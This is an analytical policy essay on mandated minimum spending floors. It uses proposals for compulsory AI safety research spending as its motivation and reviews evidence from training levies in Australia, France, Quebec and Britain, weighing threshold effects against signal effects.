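# Legally required minimum spending on safety work: the effect of the threshold and the effect of the signal

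## How a spending floor could change what firms do

A spending floor is a law that requires firms to spend at least a set share of their payroll, revenue or another quantity on a named purpose. Australia, France and Quebec have imposed spending floors for worker training, China and Brazil for research, India for corporate social projects, and China, South Korea and Hong Kong for safety at work. Some lawmakers and researchers now want to require AI developers to devote a minimum share of their resources to safety research, meaning work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm.

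A spending floor can change what firms do in two ways. The *threshold effect* is the change caused by the size of the required share and the cost of missing it. A firm that spends too little has to pay for falling short, and it no longer faces that cost once it reaches the required share. The *signal effect* is the change caused by what managers conclude from the legislature's decision to pass the law and from the number it chose. They may conclude that safety work deserves more attention, that the number is what a normal firm spends, or that stricter rules are coming.

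Whoever sets the floor needs to know whether it affects firms through the threshold, the signal, or both. If only the threshold matters, a floor below what firms already spend has no effect. If the signal also matters, a low floor might still help, or it might do harm because firms that spend generously may decide they have been spending too much.

### The parts of a spending floor

Quebec's 1995 training law has all the parts of a spending floor in a simple form. Covered firms had to spend 1% of their payroll on training or pay the difference to the provincial government (Dostie, *Do Train-or-Pay Schemes Really Increase Training Levels?*, 2012). The *rate* was 1%, and the *base*, the quantity to which the rate applies, was payroll. *Eligible spending*, which is whatever a firm may count towards the floor, included only structured training that was directly related to the job or that other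 workplaces recognised. The *covered firms* were those with payrolls above 1 million Canadian dollars in 1996 and above $250,000 by 1998. The *penalty* was the shortfall, so a firm that spent 0.4% of its payroll owed the remaining 0.6%. A charge equal to the difference between the floor and the firm's eligible spending is a *pay-or-spend levy*.

Lawmakers can choose among many bases for calculating a spending floor. In *Understanding Training Levies*, a study for a British government skills body, Gospel (2012) listed payroll, turnover, output, contract value, production costs and profits as bases for levies, and put the usual range for European payroll levies at 0.1% to 2.5%. Kenya has used several bases at once. The World Bank's *Financing vocational training in Sub-Saharan Africa* describes Kenyan training levies of 0.25% of turnover on builders and sawmills, 2% of net takings on hotels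 and restaurants, and a charge per metric ton on plantations.

The base affects who ends up paying. Employers can pass part of a payroll charge on to workers as lower wages, but a charge on profits is harder to pass on in that way. The base also determines which firms must spend in a given year. A floor on profits requires nothing from a firm that is losing money, even a large one. And because the duty is to spend a share of the base, a firm can meet it by shrinking the base, for example by moving costs out of the "research budget", without spending any more on the required work.

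The definition of eligible spending is the part of a spending floor most open to abuse. Gospel warned that firms may repackage planning and production meetings as training. Such *relabelling*, in which firms report existing or unrelated costs as eligible spending, has also been a problem for Britain's apprenticeship levy, which pays only for apprenticeships. *Levying Up* (2025), from the Fabian Society, a left-leaning British think tank, reports that employers rebadged training they already gave as apprenticeships. Widening the definition removes that temptation, but more of the money can then go to training firms would have provided anyway. When Britain's Labour Party planned to let the levy pay for other kinds of training, the Institute for Fiscal Studies warned of "significant deadweight costs" of this kind, according to Stein, in *IFS calls for uniform subsidy rate for apprenticeship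 levy*. A legislature wants *additional spending*, which would not have happened without the law, and neither a narrow nor a wide definition guarantees it.

The apprenticeship levy is a *pooled levy*, not a spending floor. A pooled levy charges all covered firms and returns money only for approved activities. According to the OECD, employers pay 0.5% of payroll above £3 million and can then draw on the funds for apprenticeships. Gospel calls this design "pay and claim", and calls a levy that a firm escapes by training enough "train or pay". Under a pooled levy, the firm pays first and has to apply to get its money back. In Nigeria, firms could generally recover no more than 60% of what they had paid, and the World Bank found that fewer than 15% of them applied. However, a pooled levy can keep rewarding a firm after it has recovered its own contribution, while a pay-or-spend levy offers no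 reward for spending above the floor. Mauritius, for example, in principle allowed grants of up to twice the levy a firm had paid.

Ziderman (2016), in *Funding Mechanisms for Financing Vocational Training*, distinguishes levies meant to make companies train workers from those that only raise money for public training centres, usually at 1% to 2% of the wage bill. A rise in training under the second kind is weak evidence of how firms respond to a spending minimum.

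Two other policy instruments resemble a spending floor. A *performance standard* requires a result and lets the firm decide how much to spend on it, as when a licensing rule requires food handlers to have certain skills. A spending floor sets only the amount, so a firm can comply fully by paying for training or research that achieves nothing. A *duty to disclose* requires a firm to publish what it spends but sets no minimum. It may still affect what the firm does, through embarrassment or pressure from customers.

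### Why firms may spend too little on safety research

The usual argument for requiring firms to spend is that others receive some of the benefits. For example, a firm may pay to train a worker whom a rival then hires away. Gospel describes how this "poaching" discourages firms that would otherwise train. Recent American evidence is consistent with this account, but indirect. Dillon and Kahn (2025) linked records of firms, jobs and vacancies and found that state training grants are more common in markets where employers face a greater risk of poaching.

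In *Should Firms be Required to Pay for Vocational Training?*, Stevens (1999) models the argument. In the model, there may be too little training because trainees cannot borrow or insure against uncertain earnings, or because firms benefit from training that other firms paid for. In either case, requiring firms to invest in training, or subsidizing training through a tax on profits, can make some people better off and nobody worse off.

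Rivals can similarly benefit from a developer's safety research by reading a paper or copying a method. Suppose a project costs $10 million. It would save the developer that pays for it $6 million, and four competitors that adopt the result would save $3 million each. The project is worth $18 million in total, but no single developer has a reason to fund it.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that leading AI companies face this problem. Economists find that benefits spill over more often from intangible assets, such as algorithms, than from other assets, and companies also have to pay for basic research before anyone knows whether it will work. Companies have extensively refined reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and much other safety research also consists of small improvements to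 established techniques. But Trout suspects a shortage of exploratory research, such as attempts to build systems that are safe by design.

A shared reputation adds to the problem. One careless developer could cause an accident that turns the public and regulators against the whole industry, so each company gains from its competitors' precautions and has some reason to skimp on its own.

The argument is plausible, but Trout infers it from how research markets usually behave and does not measure the size of the shortfall. He also works for a company that insures AI risks, and he favours compulsory insurance as the remedy. Still, his diagnosis points to a weakness in spending floors. A developer that must spend a given sum on safety research will tend to choose the projects most useful to itself, which are likely to be the incremental ones it already had reasons to fund. A pooled levy that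 paid for exploratory work at a common institute would address the leakage more directly, but the people who build the systems would no longer choose the projects.

### The threshold effect

Let *r* be the floor and *s* the share of the base that a firm puts into eligible spending. Under a pay-or-spend levy the firm pays *s* for the activity and, if *s* is below *r*, a further *r* − *s* to the state. Its total outlay is

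*s* + max(*r* − *s*, 0) = max(*s*, *r*).

The total is therefore always *r* for a firm below the floor. Suppose a firm has a payroll of $10 million under a 1% floor. If it spends $40,000 on training, it owes a levy of $60,000, and if it spends $70,000, it owes $30,000. Either way it pays $100,000, so the extra $30,000 of training costs it nothing. A firm that already spends $120,000 owes no levy, and the next dollar of training costs it a full dollar, as it did before the law.

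What a firm does also depends on the benefit it gets from the spending, *b*(*s*), and we assume that each further dollar brings less benefit than the one before. Without a law, a profit-seeking firm spends until the last dollar returns exactly one dollar, at a level we call *s*₀. With the law, it chooses the *s* that maximizes *b*(*s*) − max(*s*, *r*).

If *s*₀ is below *r*, further spending up to *r* is free, so the firm keeps spending as long as the activity has any value to it. It stops at *r*, because each additional dollar then costs the firm a full dollar and returns less than a dollar. If *s*₀ is above *r*, the firm faces the same marginal price as before and has no reason to change its spending. The threshold effect therefore raises spending to the floor at firms that were below it and doesn't change spending at other firms. A floor is *binding* for a firm if it exceeds what the firm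 would have spent without the law.

Some firms below the floor will pay the levy instead of spending more on training. A business may have no use for more training, or may find that eligible courses aren't worth the staff time needed to plan and document them. Dostie reports that 1,169 Quebec firms missed the 1% requirement in 2004 and paid a total of $14.6 million, or about $12,500 each. *Designing payroll levies for firm training*, which uses South Africa's levy of the late 1990s as its case, likewise argues that whether a levy stimulates new training depends on transaction costs and on what the firm gets back.

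The effect of a floor also depends on the size of the penalty. If the charge is *k* times the gap, a dollar of eligible spending below the floor costs the firm 1 − *k* dollars. With *k* at one half, spending is half price, and a firm that sees little value in it will stop short of *r*. With *k* at 2, each dollar spent saves two dollars of penalty, so the firm gains even from spending it considers worthless. Weak enforcement lowers the effective penalty. If officials collect it one time in four, a firm that weighs only the expected cost will treat it as a penalty a quarter of the size. The World Bank found that most of the African training levies it examined carried fines or prison terms for non-payment, but that governments either did not use these sanctions or did not apply them to very small firms. The reason was that such a firm might owe less than it would cost to pursue, about US$12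 in Zimbabwe. The rate in a statute can therefore be much higher than the rate firms face.

### The signal effect

Under the derivation above, a firm that spends 3% has no reason to react to a 1% floor. If such firms do react, the cause is something other than the penalty, and they might have drawn any of three conclusions from the floor.

Firms may conclude that the purpose matters more than they had thought. In that case spending should rise everywhere, including among firms far above the floor and firms the law does not cover. Gospel lists greater awareness of training among the possible benefits of levies, and his interviews with British employers suggested that training had become part of company routine and that managers had begun to plan it further ahead. This support is weak because he interviewed only 26 employers, drawn mostly from lists that the levy operators supplied, and because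 those levies paid grants, which may themselves have changed the routines.

Managers may instead read the number as a description of what is normal or sufficient. Those at a firm spending 0.4% would then feel that they lag behind, and those at a firm spending 3% would see that they could cut two thirds of their budget and still comply. This norm would encourage both firms to move their spending towards *r*. *Levelling down* is a fall in spending towards the floor among firms that used to exceed it. Gospel lists a "levelling effect" among the risks of training levies, in which some firms train more, others train less, and there might be no net gain. He takes this possibility from earlier literature and does not estimate its size.

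A firm that sees the law as a first step, and expects the floor to rise or inspections to follow, may also spend more than it currently has to, either to prepare or to persuade the government that no further rules are necessary. In a parallel case, American reactor operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The institute inspects plants and relies mostly on peer pressure. Trout cites scholars of the industry who think a standing threat of stricter regulation was crucial to keeping the arrangement going. That case involved no spending floor, so it supports only the general idea that firms respond to rules they fear as well as to rules already in force.

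A mandate can also worsen the attitudes it was meant to improve. A review of training policy for NCVER, Australia's national centre for vocational education research, drew on published studies and interviews in Australia and abroad. It concluded that national levies without a specific target tend to cause resentment and superficial compliance, and to make employers see training as a cost. Managers who come to see training as a tax rather than an investment may well do the minimum.

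### Three firms under a 1% floor

An example shows how much depends on how high spenders react. Three firms with equal payrolls spend 0.4%, 1.2% and 3% of payroll on training, and a government introduces a floor of 1%. The rows marked "with norm" assume that every firm above the floor moves halfway down to it, a fraction invented for the illustration.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
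| No law | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 1.53% |
| 1% floor, threshold effect alone | 1.0% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 1.73% |
| 1% floor, with norm | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 1.37% |
| 2% floor, threshold effect alone | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.33% |
| 2% floor, with norm | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.17% |

Under the threshold effect alone, a 1% floor raises total spending by 13%. When the norm is added, total spending falls by 11%, even though all three firms comply and an official who looked only at compliance would report complete success. Firms B and C do not have to move halfway to the floor for the total to fall. Firm A adds 0.6 percentage points, and firms B and C together exceed the floor by 2.2 points, so the total falls once they give up more than about 27% of that excess.

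A 2% floor gives a better outcome even with the norm at full strength, because it forces two firms to spend more and leaves less spending above the floor to lose. Levelling down is mainly a danger when the floor is low compared with what the leading firms already spend. An industry would be exposed to it if one or two companies did most of the safety work and the rest did little.

### Telling the two effects apart

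The most informative evidence is a record of which firms changed their spending. The threshold effect alone would raise spending among firms that were below the floor and leave it unchanged among those above. A rise among firms already above the floor suggests that they took the law as a message that the purpose matters, or that they fear stricter rules. A fall among them suggests that they took the floor as the norm. Averages cannot show these differences, so a researcher needs each firm's spending from before the law. The researcher also needs to compare these firms with similar ones the law doesn't cover, because a firm that spent unusually much in one year will often spend less in the next for reasons of its own, which looks just like levelling down.

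It also helps to know whether the response grew with the rate. In the example, firm B has no reason to react to a 1% floor but a strong reason to react to a 2% floor. If firms respond about equally to a trivial rate and a demanding one, cost is unlikely to be the cause.

Reported shares may show *bunching*, an unusually large number of firms at or just above the floor. Bunching is good evidence that firms pay attention to the floor, but much weaker evidence about why. A firm could report a share of *r* because it raised spending to avoid a levy, cut spending towards a norm, or relabelled other costs to reach the required figure.

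Timing can also help separate the two effects. A levy costs a firm nothing until the duty begins, but managers can draw conclusions from a law as soon as the government announces it. An early response therefore suggests a signal effect, although some firms may start early because they need a year or two to build up a training department or a research team. If only the levy held spending up, spending should fall after a repeal, but it could also fall because firms take the repeal to mean that the purpose no longer matters. Spending that persists suggests that beliefs or habits have changed, though it may also reflect staff and equipment that are expensive to shed.

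Exempt firms are especially useful for separating the two effects, because they know about the law but don't have to comply with it. If their spending rises when the law is introduced, the threshold cannot be the direct cause, although they may be reacting to competitors who have started to train more. Researchers often use such firms instead to estimate the effect of the requirement itself. When Quebec freed firms with payrolls between $250,000 and $1 million from the 1% rule in 2004, Dostie compared their training with that of smaller firms, which the law had never covered, and larger ones, which it still did. He then set the result against the same comparison in neighbouring Ontario, which made no such change.

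That design is well suited to finding the threshold effect. But it subtracts out the effect of any message that reached all Quebec firms equally, so the law could have shifted attitudes across the province even if the study found no difference. Detecting such a shift would require comparing Quebec's exempt firms with Ontario firms of the same size, ideally starting before the law took effect.

None of these tests is decisive, because legislatures change the cost and the message together. A government that raises a floor from 1% to 2% makes falling short more expensive, and it also tells every firm that the purpose has become more important and that the normal amount is now 2%. Stricter enforcement also does both, since an inspection raises the expected penalty and shows that officials are serious. A response that grows with the rate could therefore come from the threshold effect or from firms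 treating a higher number as a stronger signal. Laboratory experiments can separate the two by stating a minimum to some participants without enforcing it, which few governments have had reason to try.

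## Australia's Training Guarantee, 1990 to 1996

From July 1990 to June 1994, Australia's Training Guarantee required larger employers to spend a minimum share of payroll on training. Parliament then suspended the requirement, and a new government abolished it in 1996. France already had a similar law, but the Australian scheme was short, which helps separate the threshold effect from the signal effect. The national statistics office surveyed employers before the scheme began, twice while it was in force, and again two years after the suspension.

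### What the Act required

Australia's *Training Guarantee (Administration) Act 1990* required employers to spend at least 1% of their annual payroll on eligible training in each of the first two years, and 1.5% from July 1992. An employer that spent less owed the Tax Office a charge equal to the shortfall.

Employers with payrolls below 200,000 Australian dollars were exempt, as were most charities. The payroll limit was roughly the pay of eight average employees in 1990, and it rose each year with average earnings. An employer that reached the limit owed 1% on its whole payroll, not only on the part above the limit.

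Parliament wanted a signal effect as well as a threshold effect. The Act's objects include increasing spending by employers, spreading the effort more fairly among them, and "accelerating change in industry perceptions of the value of employment related training". Parliament meant to achieve all of these through the guaranteed minimum.

Only "structured" training counted. A suitably qualified or experienced person had to design or approve each programme. Before it began, the employer had to identify the skills it would teach, the method, and either the expected outcomes or a way to measure the gain in productivity. On-the-job training qualified if it included periods of instruction, but ordinary work under general supervision did not. Employers could count a wide range of costs, including the wages of staff while they attended, fees, travel, meals, child care, training rooms, and planning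 and accounting for the training. For an apprentice, they could claim a flat $1,000 instead of the actual cost. One per cent of payroll paid for about eight hours of training per employee a year at the costs employers reported in 1993.

The charges went into a fund that paid for running the scheme and for training in the states. To receive this money, a state had to promise not to use it to replace its own training budget. Employers faced no such condition and could count training they had always provided toward the required minimum.

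Parliament loosened the rules in April 1994 through the *Training Guarantee (Administration) Amendment Act 1994*. Employers no longer had to subtract government subsidies from their claims, and the flat amount for an apprentice rose to $2,260. They could also carry spending above the minimum forward for up to two years, or postpone a shortfall and make it up over the same period. Spending above the minimum had previously had no effect on the charge, but it could now reduce a later one. The change had almost no time to work because Parliament suspended the scheme twelve weeks later.

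By 1994, employers could also be exempted from the charge as "outstanding trainers", for either one year or three, if they met a standard set by regulation. An employer spending well above the 1.5% minimum owed no charge anyway, so the exemption could save it little beyond paperwork and the risk of falling short in a lean year. The exemption may have mattered mainly as a signal. Employers could infer that the government expected more than the minimum from a good trainer, which might have kept high spenders from treating 1.5% as enough.

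### What employers spent

The Australian Bureau of Statistics asked employers about their structured training in four September quarters. Smith and Freeland (2002), in *Industry training*, put the results side by side:

| | 1989 | 1990 | 1993 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum in force | None | 1% (first quarter) | 1.5% | None |
| Spending, % of payroll | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Private employers, % of payroll | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
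| Public employers, % of payroll | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Employers that trained, % | 22 | 24 | 25 | 18 |
| Spending per employee | $133 | $163 | $191 | $186 |
| Training hours per employee | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The share of payroll that employers spent on training rose while the scheme was in force and fell after it ended, but more than half of the rise between 1989 and 1993 had happened by the September quarter of 1990. The scheme was then at most three months old, and employers had until the following June to reach 1%. Some may have started early to be ready, or because they took the law as a sign that training mattered. But the 1989 survey was a pilot and there was no earlier one, so spending may already have been rising before the scheme began. Employers may also have reported their training more fully because they now had to document it.

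The private-sector average was above 1.5% before the scheme began, so the threshold could only affect employers that spent less than the average. Many of these did no training, and one would expect a good number to start. Yet the share of employers that trained rose only from 22% to 25%, and the Bureau later put the 1993 figure at 22.6%. This share is a rough measure because it counts a shop with three staff the same as a bank, and many of the smallest employers were exempt. Still, most of the extra money probably came from employers that already trained. Some of them will have been below the threshold, and the threshold effect would have raised their spending. Others may have been above it and spent more for reasons other than the charge.

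Public employers, which the scheme also covered, spent more than 3% of payroll on training throughout. Their average did not fall towards the official minimum of 1.5%, as it should have if that minimum had become their norm. This is some evidence against levelling down, although some organisations may have cut spending while others increased it, and public managers may base training decisions more on their budgets than on a training law.

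The extra money also bought little additional training. Between 1989 and 1993, training spending per employee rose by 44%, but training hours per employee rose by only 2%. Higher pay explains part of the difference, since payroll per employee grew by about 10%. The rest must reflect more expensive training or fuller recording of its costs. A spending requirement gives employers a reason to count travel, meals and planning time that they used to ignore.

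The recession of 1990–91 makes the comparison harder still. It hit manufacturing especially hard and weakened employers' incentive to train, according to *Kirby comes of age* (2023), the Dusseldorp Skills Forum's review of Australian apprenticeships and traineeships. If so, training would have fallen without the scheme, and the rise to 1993 understates its effect. But the recession may also have inflated training's share of payroll. A firm that spends $200,000 of its $10 million payroll on training spends 2%. If layoffs cut its payroll to $9 million and its training budget stays the same, it spends 2.2%. Closures could also raise the average if the firms that failed had trained less than the survivors.

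When the Training Guarantee began, the federal government also dropped a subsidy for apprentices' off-the-job training, except for group schemes, according to another paper from the Dusseldorp Skills Forum (2023). That probably reduced training. The national series cannot show how much of the rise the law caused, because there was no comparable group of employers outside the scheme.

### The metal manufacturers

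In one study, researchers surveyed 66 metal manufacturers in 1989 and returned in 1992, when 58 were still in business and 43 supplied data. The lowest levels of spending on training had risen, and the range had narrowed. Employers were also more likely to accept that training was their responsibility.

The narrower range is consistent with high spenders levelling down but does not establish that they did, because a rise at the bottom alone could have produced it. Suppose the companies in an industry spend between 0% and 5% of payroll on training, and a 1% floor brings the lowest up to 1%. The range shrinks from five points to four even though no company has cut its training.

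Attrition may also have affected the range, which depends only on the highest and lowest spenders, because 23 of the original 66 companies were missing in 1992. Even if companies had dropped out at random, there was only about a 42% chance that both the highest and the lowest spender of 1989 were still in the sample. If either was missing, the range would have narrowed without any company changing its behaviour. The companies that closed or did not reply were probably not a random selection. If high spenders did cut back, a recession that hit their industry especially hard is at least as plausible a reason as a 1% norm. The study therefore supports the threshold effect at the bottom of the range and leaves levelling down as a possibility.

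Its finding on attitudes is more interesting for the signal effect. During the scheme's first two years, employers came to see training as their job, much as Parliament had hoped. Yet most of them opposed the scheme, citing its administrative costs and failure to address the quality of training. They may have agreed with its purpose but resented how it worked. Or they may have learned what a responsible employer was supposed to say.

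### Paperwork and doubtful courses

The complaints about paperwork and quality both stem from the requirement that employers specify skills, methods and outcomes in advance. Parliament wanted to keep the administrative burden on employers as small as the scheme's aims allowed, but it needed this requirement to exclude training in name only. Firms with useful but informal training had to write it up before it could count, and a poor course could still qualify if the employer described it properly.

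Hampson's *Training Reform*, a critical history of Australian training policy, describes two ways employers avoided change. Some paid the charge and carried on as before, presumably because they found qualifying courses not worth the paperwork. Others took advantage of loosely applied rules to claim for "much bogus training activity". These bogus courses are relabelling, and they would also have raised the official figures, which rely on employers' reports. Hampson favours stronger state intervention in training and does not count either group, so his account shows that the problems existed but not how common they were.

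He traces the weakness to the scheme's design. In 1987 the unions had proposed a national fund financed by a levy on employers. Employers could have recovered 80% of their contribution, but only after their own workers and unions agreed that the training was genuine. Workers would have been well placed to recognise a sham course, though they would also have had an interest in approving training that raised their pay. The Labor government instead chose a lighter scheme run through the tax system.

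The federal employment department published its own evaluation in two volumes, Fraser's *Training guarantee* (1996). The Australian Council of Trade Unions' *New national skills levy so employers help pay* (2025) cites a government review, presumably this one, as finding that the scheme improved the quality of training. It also reports that some employers were three to six times as likely as "other employers" to say that training had improved management attitudes, planning and consultation with staff, but it does not identify either group. If the first group consists of employers that expanded their training because of the scheme, those with the most favourable view of training may have selected themselves into it. The results are consistent with a change in attitudes, but they are employers' own judgements, reported by an organisation that wants the scheme back.

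Academics were more critical. Smith and Freeland describe a general view that the scheme failed to raise training for most employees in any significant or lasting way, citing Teicher's *The Training Guarantee, a good idea gone wrong* (1995).

### After the suspension

The *Training Guarantee (Suspension) Act 1994* set the minimum rate at 0% for the two years from July 1994 and removed the charge. Hampson attributes the decision partly to criticism of poor policing. The Liberal–National government that took office in March 1996 abolished the scheme before the rate could return to 1.5%.

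Employers spent less on training once the charge was gone. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics, training spending fell from 2.86% of wages in the September quarter of 1993 to 2.54% in the same quarter of 1996, and training time fell from 5.55 to 4.91 hours per employee. The share of employers that trained staff fell from 22.6% to 17.8%, and most of the fall was among employers with fewer than 100 staff.

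Employers that still trained spent $268 per employee in 1996, up from $238 in 1993. Comparing these amounts with the averages for all employees shows that employers providing training had about 80% of the workforce in 1993 and 69% in 1996, so the decline came largely from employers that gave up structured training altogether. That fits a threshold effect, since employers that had trained only to avoid the charge would be the first to stop. The higher spending among the rest does not prove greater enthusiasm for training. Wages had risen, and if the employers that stopped had been the lowest spenders, the average among the others would have gone up without any of them doing more.

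The threshold explanation does not fit perfectly, because many employers with fewer than 100 staff were below the payroll limit and had never owed the charge. If these employers also stopped training, the threshold cannot be the direct reason they did so. They might have taken the suspension to mean that training no longer mattered, or they might have been responding to changes in the labour market. Casual work was spreading, and employers with many casual staff spent less than half as much on training per employee as the others. But this shift cannot explain the whole decline, because spending also fell among employers with few casual staff and rose among those with many.

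Researchers disagreed about how to read the decline. Smith and Billett (2004), in *Mechanisms for increasing employer contributions to training*, recount that Hall, Buchanan and Considine saw a flight of employers from training after the repeal, while Cully and Richardson suspected small employers of hoping to free ride on others. Smith and Billett thought these claims too broad, because surveys of workers gave a different picture:

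| Workers who had, % | 1989 | 1993 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-job training | 71.8 | 81.8 | 71.6 |
| An in-house course | 34.9 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| An external course | 9.8 | 11.8 | 20.0 |

On-the-job training became more common during the scheme and less common after it ended. In-house courses, the closest match to what the law rewarded, became slightly less common while it was in force and recovered afterwards. External courses grew fastest after it ended. The worker survey and the employer spending survey can both be accurate, because workers count many things as training that employers leave out. But the worker survey shows no sign that the scheme led more people to take courses, or that ending it led fewer to.

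The scheme may have had some lasting effect. Private employers spent 2.3% of payroll on training in 1996, up from 1.7% in 1989. *'You value what you pay for'*, by Hall, Buchanan and Considine, concludes from the scheme that employers who invest heavily in their workers' skills have strong reasons to use those skills. A firm that the law had pushed into training might therefore have found it worth continuing. However, the private figure was already 2.2% in the scheme's first quarter, so much of the apparent gain depends on the 1989 pilot survey. Firms also had other reasons to train. Smith and Freeland report that in 1996, among employers that had recently increased structured training, 32% cited new technology, 25% cited changes in management and 18% cited regulations or industrial awards.

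On balance, the evidence from the suspension suggests a threshold effect. The number of employers that trained and the hours they provided fell below pre-scheme levels, which would be unlikely if the scheme had changed attitudes broadly and lastingly. A smaller change in attitude among the larger private employers remains possible.

### The unions' case for revival

In August 2025 the ACTU called for the scheme's return at 1.5% of payroll. It claimed that employers' training expenditure had risen by 18% under the original, despite the recession. The unions do not state which years or which measure they used, and the official series yields many answers:

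| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payroll, all employers | 1989 to 1990 | +18% |
| Share of payroll, all employers | 1989 to 1993 | +32% |
| Share of payroll, all employers | 1990 to 1993 | +12% |
| Share of payroll, private employers | 1990 to 1993 | +18% |
| Hours per employee | 1989 to 1993 | +2% |

The 18% figure is therefore correct on at least two readings. The first covers a period in which the scheme operated for only three months. The second fits the unions' description better because it spans the recession, but it leaves out the public sector, where spending barely changed. Neither shows what employers would have spent without the law. Growth in wages and employment even raised total dollar spending by 7% between 1993 and 1996, although employers no longer had a duty to spend for most of that period.

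Unions and employers also use different measures in the current debate. Unions cite a 14% decline since 2007 in the share of workers who receive work-related training, a figure from *Learning curve*, a study by the Australian economic research body CEDA. The Australian Industry Group, which represents employers, responds in *New data new insights work related training in Australia remains strong* that investment in paid training time reached a record of at least $3.7 billion in 2024. Both can be right, because a growing workforce and rising wages can increase the total even as a smaller share of workers receives training.

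## Training levies in France, Quebec and Britain

Australia suspended its training requirement for every employer at once, so researchers had no similar group still subject to it for comparison. Quebec offers a better test because it raised the payroll threshold for its 1% rule in 2004 and again in 2015, each time exempting some employers while larger ones stayed covered. France required minimum spending for much longer, from 1972 to 2014, and its figures show which firms such a requirement can affect. Britain has mostly relied on pooled levies, and its latest one has mainly changed what large employers do.

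### France's floor, 1972 to 2014

A law of July 1971 required French firms to spend a minimum share of their wage bill on training staff. Firms that did not spend the required share had to pay a tax instead. The share was 0.8% from January 1972 and 1% from January 1974, according to IPP's *Participation des employeurs à la formation professionnelle continue (PEFPC)*, a table of past rates from a French policy institute. It later reached 1.6% for firms with more than 20 employees, 1.05% for those with 10 to 20 and 0.55% for smaller ones, according to Clés du social, a French website on labour relations.

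Insee, the French statistics office, measured what firms actually spent in 2014, the last year of the old rules:

| Firm size | Legal minimum | Average spending in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 19 employees | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| 2,000 employees or more | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| All firms with 10 or more | 1.05% or 1.6% | 2.7% |

The largest firms spent more than twice the minimum, and telecommunications companies spent over 4%. The minimum could have been binding for some of these firms, but hardly for most. Small firms spent just over the minimum on average.

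Small firms' average spending rate probably overstates how much they trained. Insee (2025) counts compulsory contributions as well as courses and trainees' wages, so a firm that paid the whole charge and trained nobody would still show a rate of about 1.05%. If every small firm was at or above that rate, firms spending 2.05% or more accounted for at most a quarter of the group's wages. Many of the others must have been close to the minimum, and some may have paid the charge and done little training.

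The French figures also give some evidence against levelling down. After four decades of a legal minimum, large firms still spent far more than it required, and Insee reports that the overall rate had changed little over time. We cannot know what these firms would have spent without the law, but if managers had taken the legal rate as the norm, the gap would probably have narrowed.

A chapter in an examination file from INSP (2017), the school for France's senior civil servants, argues that the obligation made training spending less efficient. The government eventually abandoned the "train or pay" principle. Under the law of 5 March 2014, which took effect in January 2015, firms with 300 or more employees no longer had to spend a minimum on their own training plans, and firms with 10 to 299 had to spend less than before, according to Insee. Firms still had to pay into pooled funds for other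 purposes, such as individual training accounts and training leave, and the total obligation became 1% of wages for all firms with at least 11 employees.

Insee's figures stop before the reform took effect, so they don't show whether firms cut training once they were free to. The new rules would allow a reasonable comparison, because a firm with 310 employees lost the duty completely and one with 290 kept a smaller version of it. However, firms of this size may already have been spending well above the minimum. If so, the threshold effect should produce little change on either side of the size cutoff, and a clear fall on one side would suggest that the duty had mattered as a signal. Researchers would also have to allow for the individual accounts, which gave workers another way to get training.

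France has since moved further from a general minimum spending requirement. Employers remain responsible for keeping their workers employable, but they decide how much to spend on it. France compétences (2024), the public body that distributes training money, reports that since 2018 the pooled funds for firms' training plans have gone mainly to firms with fewer than 50 employees. Some industries have kept their own levies, agreed between employers and unions. These levies supplied 26% of the public and pooled money committed to training employees in 2024, up from 19% in 2022 (France compétences, 2026). Industries may be replacing the requirement the state dropped, although the levies' share would also rise if other sources shrank.

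### Quebec's 1% rule

Quebec adopted its law in June 1995, after a tax credit for training had produced mixed results. Employers that fall short of 1% pay the difference into a fund that supports training across the province. The law covers public bodies, municipalities, hospitals and schools as well as private firms, and it lets employers choose the training.

The rule has applied to very different numbers of employers over time:

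| Year | Payroll at which the rule applied (Canadian dollars) | Employers covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $1 million | |
| 1997 | $500,000 | |
| 1998 | $250,000 | about 35,000 |
| 2003 | $250,000 | 37,346 |
| 2004 | $1 million | 10,832 |
| 2014 | $1 million | 17,667 |
| 2015 | $2 million | 8,856 |

The government gave paperwork as its main reason both times it raised the limit. In 2003 it argued that the rule did more to create administrative work for small firms than to encourage training. Compliance figures gave this argument some support. Dostie reports that between 2000 and 2003 about 87% to 88% of employers with payrolls above $1 million met the requirement, compared with 68% to 70% of those with payrolls between $250,000 and $500,000. Employers that fell short often said that training brought few benefits for its cost, that trained workers might leave, or that training was hard to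 plan and organise.

These releases come close to separating the threshold effect from the signal effect. The law stayed in force, and the government kept telling employers that training mattered. In 2007 it renamed the law to give more weight to skills and their recognition. A manager whose firm left the scheme would still have heard the same general message but would no longer have faced a charge. If training fell at such firms and not at others, the most likely cause is the removal of the charge.

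The two effects aren't perfectly separated, because an exemption also sends a signal. When a government says a rule isn't worth the trouble for firms of a certain size, their managers may conclude the same about training.

### The release of 2004

Dostie studied the first release with a Statistics Canada survey that followed the same workplaces over several years. The survey distinguished classroom training, which has a set format and content, from on-the-job training, in which a colleague or supervisor helps informally during working hours. Only classroom training closely resembles what the law rewarded. He measured the share of employees who received each kind in 1999, 2001 and 2003, before the release, and in 2005, after it.

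The share of employees in classroom training at the released workplaces fell from 34.7% in 2003 to 23.1% in 2005. The share receiving on-the-job training rose from 36.7% to 43.7%. Dostie then compared these changes with those at other Quebec workplaces and with the pattern in Ontario:

| Estimated effect of the release, percentage points | Classroom training | On-the-job training |
|---|---|---|
| Within Quebec | −9.9 | +3.7 (not significant) |
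| Quebec compared with Ontario | −7.1 | +10.9 |

Dostie concluded that employers had replaced one kind of training with the other, and that the law had not raised the overall level.

The fall in classroom training is the better supported of the two results because it appears in both comparisons, although in the comparison with Ontario it is significant only at the 10% level. The rise in on-the-job training depends heavily on the comparison with Ontario, since within Quebec alone it was too small to distinguish from chance.

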